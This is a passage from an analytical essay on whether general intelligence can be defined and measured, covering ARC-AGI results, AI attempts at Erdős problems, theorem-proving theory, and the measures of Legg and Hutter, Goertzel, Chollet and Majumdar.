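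Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's argument therefore applies to an agent only when what the agent wants to predict is a simple function of what it observes.

### Compositional sparsity

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio make a similar argument that does not depend on physics in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025). They call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, and they claim that every efficiently computable function has this property. They conclude that it is very likely present in all current learning problems, and argue that deep networks succeed because they exploit it.

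Suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible values. A table of its outputs for every combination of inputs has $10^8$ entries. But if the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it consists of seven functions with two inputs each. With ten values per input, each of these needs a table of 100 entries, so all seven need 700.

The claim that every efficiently computable function has such a form is easy to understand for digital computation. A program that runs in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit with polynomially many gates, and each gate needs only two inputs.

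However, this makes the property too common to explain which problems are learnable. Pseudorandom functions have it too, and no efficient learner can predict them. In the example with eight inputs, a learner usually sees only the final output, not the outputs of the seven inner functions. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that important questions about learning and optimization are still open. Their argument is a much better reason to expect that compact solutions exist than to expect that a search will find them.

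### Finding rules from a few examples

AI systems provide more direct evidence that searchers can find solutions. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues presented ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a system can find rules from examples. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, objects might fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything but the largest shape might disappear. A 30-by-30 grid with ten colours has $10^{900}$ possible colourings, so random guessing would almost certainly fail.

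Chollet and colleagues reported a best score of 3.0%. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, at $2.20 per task. The best score had risen to 92.5% by July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

Some of the systems searched explicitly for programs. The company Poetiq built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that wrote programs, ran them on the example grids and revised the ones that failed. It scored 54%, the best result for a system of its kind in December 2025. A paper on language models that improve themselves at evolutionary program search won second prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. But NVARC, the team that won that year's main competition with 24%, trained neural networks to produce the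 answer grids directly. The leaders of November 2026 are general-purpose models, and their scores don't show whether they found the rules by something like program search.

In ARC-AGI-3, a later test, the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic models of the games and invented its own shorthand for them. This resembles program induction, but it is only a hint about how the model solves ARC-AGI-2, where it may work differently.

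The structure a system used is easier to identify when its designers built it in. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that keeps track of each cell's row and column. Its developers first tried to train a function to guide an evolutionary search for the right grid, but this worked poorly, and the network they had built to propose candidate answers proved more useful. After about four hours of training and testing on a single graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier benchmark. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grid format. The figures are the company's own, but they suggest that a representation can capture what one set of tasks needs and miss most of what a closely related set needs.

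The rise from 3% to 96% shows that the early systems failed because of their own limits, not because the tasks were intractable. It is weaker evidence about rule-finding in general, because ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that people could solve without training, and almost any rule picked at random from all possible rules would fail that test. The tasks therefore come from a small part of the space of possible problems, where the kinds of patterns people notice are enough to find the rule.

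### Open problems in mathematics

Nobody can guarantee that an open mathematical problem has a solution within reach. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. In 2026 he picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so that a computer could check the result.

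A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports attempts by Astra with larger budgets. Astra eventually solved five of the 68 at least once, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

One of the five was a question Erdős first considered in 1931. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the largest of n whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that it need not be, however small the fraction.

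At these budgets, the model's success depended much more on the problem than on luck. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, once for only $47, and another in all four attempts. But it solved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 completed attempts.

The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a known theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

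The list of solved problems has also grown quickly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. This count leaves out other people's failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the same omission in earlier reports: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Drawing on a database of attempts on Erdős problems, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem while a new database reveals* put the success rate in early 2026 at one to two percent, with most successes on the easier problems.

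Bloom's choice of problems removes this bias but introduces another. He notes that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques, and he deliberately looked for problems that had resisted much effort. Two out of 68 is therefore a fair score on his list, but it is not an estimate of how often an AI system would solve the problems mathematicians meet in their daily work.

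First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, selected its problems differently and got a very different result. It used ten problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Choosing only problems with known short solutions rules out many of the hardest ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the systems could write their proofs in ordinary mathematical language and human experts graded them.

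### When theorem proving is easy

The success rates in these tests depend on which problems the tests include. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) include this dependence in their theory in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*. They consider systems that search for a proof step by step while a program such as Lean checks each step. They define "statistical provability" as the probability that a given system finds a proof within $B$ steps when its theorems come from a distribution $q_0$, and they study this instead of the worst-case difficulty of proof search.

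At each point the system sees what remains for it to prove and chooses a next step, such as applying a known lemma. It has learned from earlier attempts to estimate the chance that each possible step will lead to a proof in the remaining time, and it always takes the step with the highest estimate. Let ε be the largest error in these estimates on the situations that matter, and let L be the average number of steps it takes before it finds a proof or runs out. If the theory's assumptions hold, then with high probability

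$$\text{best possible success rate} - \text{actual success rate} \leq 2\,\varepsilon L$$

With an error of 0.01 and an average of 20 steps, the system's success rate is at most 40 percentage points below the best possible. If a good lemma cuts the average to five steps, the gap is at most 10 points. With an error of 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is 200 points, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100.

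The training data needed depends on how varied the situations are, expressed as a dimension $d$. Ignoring smaller terms, halving the error takes about $2^{d+2}$ times as much data, which is 16 times as much if $d$ is 2 and 4,096 times if $d$ is 10. Theorems are easy for such a system when their proofs are short, the right steps stand out, and the training examples cover the situations that come up. Sonoda and colleagues think real collections of theorems often have these features because they reuse the same definitions, library results and patterns of proof. Proof search in the same system of logic can look hopeless if the distribution $q_0$ is uniform over all statements or if an opponent picks the hardest ones.

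The theory depends heavily on its assumptions, however. It requires that similar situations have similar chances of success. But because the proof checker is deterministic, a perfect searcher's chance is always 0 or 1, depending on whether a proof is within reach. Steps that look nearly the same to the system must therefore either both leave a proof within reach or both rule one out. This requirement resembles Looks and Goertzel's aim that programs with similar texts behave similarly, but it is stricter, and a single wrong symbol in a proof can violate it. The theory also assumes that the training labels record correctly, on average, whether a proof is still within reach. Determining this is the problem the system is supposed to solve, and real systems can only approximate the answer by trying to find a proof.

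Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are idealized, and they have not yet measured the quantities in their bound on real proof attempts. Such measurements could help with the circularity in Looks and Goertzel's argument. Researchers could estimate the dimension and the coverage from one set of theorems, then use them to predict how well a system would do on another set before running it. This would give them a description of "realistic" theorems that does not depend on knowing which ones the system can prove.

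## Whether success on one distribution counts as general intelligence

Even if researchers could describe the problems an agent will meet, and the agent solved them quickly, it might not be generally intelligent. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, and an agent can play perfectly, without search, by using a table that lists a good move for each unfinished one. If the problem distribution contains only this game, the table is all the agent needs. Solving expected problems quickly therefore cannot be enough for general intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues made a related point about the frame problem, that reasoning from a fixed list of facts is easy but narrow.

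Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a system whose training fills a table with situations and suitable actions. In a new situation, the system uses the action stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited training data, which a video game can supply, this is enough to "solve" almost any single task. Chollet concluded that developers can give a system skill at a task they know in advance, through built-in knowledge or data, without making the system more general.

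A lookup table becomes impractical when the distribution is broad. Chess, for example, has more than $10^{40}$ positions, so no computer could store a move for each. Three measures of intelligence are attempts to define how broadly an agent must succeed, or what else it must show.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest of the three in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π interacts with an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards that add up to at most 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, its universal intelligence is

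$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum covers every computable environment of this kind, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ. So the agent's score is its expected reward under the universal distribution, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

Legg and Hutter compared IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple learner. In whatever environment it is placed, the learner fills a table with the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It repeats the most successful action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment, but little elsewhere. The learner scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

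Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58 as the next number. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to do better on average, so they gave simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations does not obviously give anyone a reason to care more about success in simple environments.

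*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. How much the more complex environments contribute depends on the language, because each has a tiny weight but there are extremely many of them. The whole ranking of agents also depends on the language, which is why Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the measure for any prior and shows that the best agent for a given prior is also the most intelligent according to that prior.

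### Goertzel's pragmatic measures

Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, let the user state the distribution. In the notation of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), where he restates the idea, an agent's pragmatic general intelligence is

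$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal over the period T. The factor τ is 1 if the period has a sensible length for judging that goal and 0 otherwise.

If ν contains only noughts and crosses, the table gets a perfect score, so this formula does not answer the objection. Goertzel also defined an efficient version, which divides each achievement by the resources Q that the agent used:

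$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

where η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units. Q includes memory, so a huge table is expensive even if looking things up in it is fast. But division can favour cheap failures. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 1,000 units scores 0.0009, while one that achieves 0.3 with 100 units scores 0.003. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating achievement and resource use as separate objectives.

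His measure of breadth comes closest to answering the objection. It takes the agent's achievement per unit of resources in each context (a combination of environment, goal and period), multiplies it by the context's weight, and scales the results so that these shares $q_c$ add up to 1. Breadth is their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits, and one that does equally well in 1,024 equally weighted contexts has 10 bits. The formula doesn't measure how different the contexts are. If each conjunction counted as a context, a table of the 1,161 conjunctions from the ten-input example would have a breadth of 10.2 bits, more than the 9.0 bits of an agent equally good at 500 different trades.

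The result therefore depends on a sensible choice of contexts and weights. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposed a prior more specific than the universal distribution, the "embodied communication prior", for agents that have bodies and interact socially.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet measured how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose a system has to reach a skill level $θ_T$ on each task T in some scope, and $ω_T$ is the value of doing so. Its intelligence over that scope is

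$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

where C runs over the courses of training that bring the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of each. The three quantities in the fraction are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

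- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of its training, added up over all the steps.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of information still missing from someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

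For example, suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, a learner starts with 20 of those bits, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. If the learner needs to receive each of the other 80 bits only once, its fraction is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. If it needs to receive each of those bits three times, it has 240 bits of experience, and its fraction is 0.4 / (0.2 + 2.4), or about 0.15.

A lookup table scores zero on this measure because its generalization difficulty is zero. If a programmer wrote the table, the untrained system already contains the solution. If training covered every situation, the shortest program for the training cases also passes the test.

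Chollet thought that the shortest program that fits past data is not always the best preparation for new data. Suppose the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "x is greater than 0" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the short rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

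The measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet's ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute, but their scores do not show how much relevant information a system had beforehand. The rise from 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does not show how much this kind of intelligence increased. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

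The choice of scope is also subjective, as Chollet acknowledged. He recommended human tasks and rejected Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because human intelligence is not universal. People can find nearly the shortest tour of a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. If general intelligence required success in every possible environment, people would not count as generally intelligent.

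### How the ranking reverses

Comparing a specialist with a generalist shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Both agents use the same resources and face ten kinds of problem, one of which is driving. The specialist scores 0.99 at driving and 0.05 at everything else, while the generalist scores 0.60 at everything. In the narrow distribution, 95% of problems are driving and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine kinds. In the broad distribution, all ten kinds are equally likely.

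| Distribution and measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, average score | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Broad, average score | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Narrow, breadth | 0.03 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Broad, breadth | 1.9 bits | 3.3 bits |

The specialist has the better average whenever driving makes up more than about 59% of the problems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the same reversal with a self-driving car that beats AIXI at driving but loses to it elsewhere. Legg and Hutter's measure can also favour either agent, depending on the choice of programming language, because a language in which the driving environment has a very short program can give driving most of the weight.

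The generalist has greater breadth under both distributions, but breadth does not measure the level of success. The generalist's breadth would be the same if it scored 0.01 at everything. A claim that an agent is general needs to include its breadth, its level of success, and the distribution over which both were measured.

Ranking these two agents by Chollet's measure requires knowing how they acquired their skills. If programmers wrote the specialist's entire driving program, its score of 0.99 adds nothing to its intelligence by that measure.

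### Majumdar's theorems

In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined unless it specifies a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. The paper's definition has nine conditions, including transfer between tasks and robustness. The breadth condition requires the agent to score at least θ on all but a fraction δ of tasks drawn from the distribution.

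One theorem concerns an agent A that faces a finite set of tasks $τ_1, …, τ_m$. Let s(τ, A) be its score on task τ. Then

$$\min_{\mu}\; E_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[s(\tau,A)\right] = \min_j\; s(\tau_j,A)$$

where μ ranges over all distributions on the tasks. The proof uses only the fact that an average is linear in the weights. An average cannot be lower than the lowest score that goes into it, and it equals that score when the worst task has all the weight. The specialist's worst average is therefore 0.05 and the generalist's is 0.60. If someone adds a task that neither can do, such as breaking a good code, both fall to zero.

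This makes a claim about all distributions very demanding, but not meaningless as Majumdar suggests. For example, the generalist averages 0.60 under every distribution over the original ten kinds of problem. But when the set includes tasks that the agent fails, a claim of generality has to name a distribution, or at least a limited class of them.

Another theorem is about "cliff sets", which are sets of failed tasks that a small shift in the distribution can reach. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent never fails under the original distribution. If slightly more than 5% of the weight moves to a task the agent fails, the agent no longer meets the condition for breadth.

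Majumdar states in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" shifts can have this effect, but the proof requires a shift larger than δ. An agent that fails 4.9% of the time is already close to the limit, so a shift of about 0.1% would make it lose its status. Its average score would fall by at most 0.001. The theorem therefore shows only that a yes-or-no label can change suddenly, even when competence barely changes.

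Other parts of the preprint are weaker. The proof that universal robustness is impossible counts any chance of a large drop in performance as a violation, but the robustness condition allows such drops up to a set probability. If the limit is 5% and a disturbance causes large drops 1% of the time, the agent still meets the condition. Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide which agents are generally intelligent. Under this theorem, no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and these agents have limited budgets. For a finite set of tasks with time limits, a tester can run the agent on each one.

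A more useful theorem, which Majumdar takes from work on learning theory, helps to separate a learner from a lookup table. If an agent has trained on n tasks from a distribution, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and on new ones from the same distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where I is the information that the trained agent keeps about its training tasks (in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits). An agent that learned a 72-bit program from 10,000 tasks has an I of at most about 50, so the gap is at most 0.1. A table that keeps ten bits about each task has an I of about 69,000, and the bound is 3.7, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. A short program that succeeds on many tasks therefore gives good evidence of success on the rest of the distribution, but the theorem says nothing about any other distribution.

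### When the problems change

Legg and Hutter pointed out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But even a good learner cannot adapt to every change. In another of their examples, a questioner points to a ten-dollar note each round and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says "yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. The first twelve rounds give no warning, and the player cannot learn from the mistake.

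Opponents can change the distribution deliberately. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. According to Chollet, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. The system also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. An opponent who knows the agent's weaknesses and can choose any task can limit the agent to its score on its worst task, which is exactly the case Majumdar's first theorem describes. How much this hurts the agent in practice depends on how hard its weaknesses are to find.

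An agent's own actions can also change which situations it faces. Suppose that in familiar situations an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and each mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation. If it then has only a 10% chance per step of returning to a familiar one, it will spend one step in eleven in unfamiliar situations in the long run. A designer who tested it only in familiar situations would expect far fewer failures than actually occur.

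In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment's responses can depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent's whole life counts as one problem. This keeps the definition consistent but makes the distribution of problems harder to estimate, because designers cannot watch the same agent live many lives.

### Adapting to new distributions

Supporters of Looks and Goertzel can reply that an agent can start with a search fitted to the problems it expects and refit it as those problems change, so it does not need one search that suits every distribution. It can use solved problems to refit the search, as OOPS and DreamCoder do. Human abilities give this reply some support. Chollet notes that people evolved for a narrow range of activities but can learn to play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra.

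The reply assumes that the distribution changes slowly enough for the agent to adapt. If an agent needs 100 problems to refit its search and the distribution stays the same for 10,000, the agent is badly prepared for 1% of them. If the distribution changes every 200 problems, it is badly prepared for half, and if the distribution changes every 50, it never catches up. Opponents make adapting harder because they can choose a new kind of problem as soon as the agent has learned the last one.

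It also assumes that the agent notices the change and survives its first mistakes, which fails in the banknote game. A further assumption is that the new problems have something in common with the old ones. If every change were equally likely, earlier problems would give no information about later ones, and the no-free-lunch theorems would apply to changes as they do to individual problems. An adaptive agent therefore still needs assumptions about a distribution, in this case the distribution of ways its problems can change.

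These assumptions can be much weaker than a list of expected problems. Chollet argues that evolution can store only information about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time. He lists objects that persist, other agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. People can use all of this knowledge in a new job or an unfamiliar game, but it helps much less with four-dimensional shapes or ten-digit multiplication, where they depend on pen and paper or a computer.
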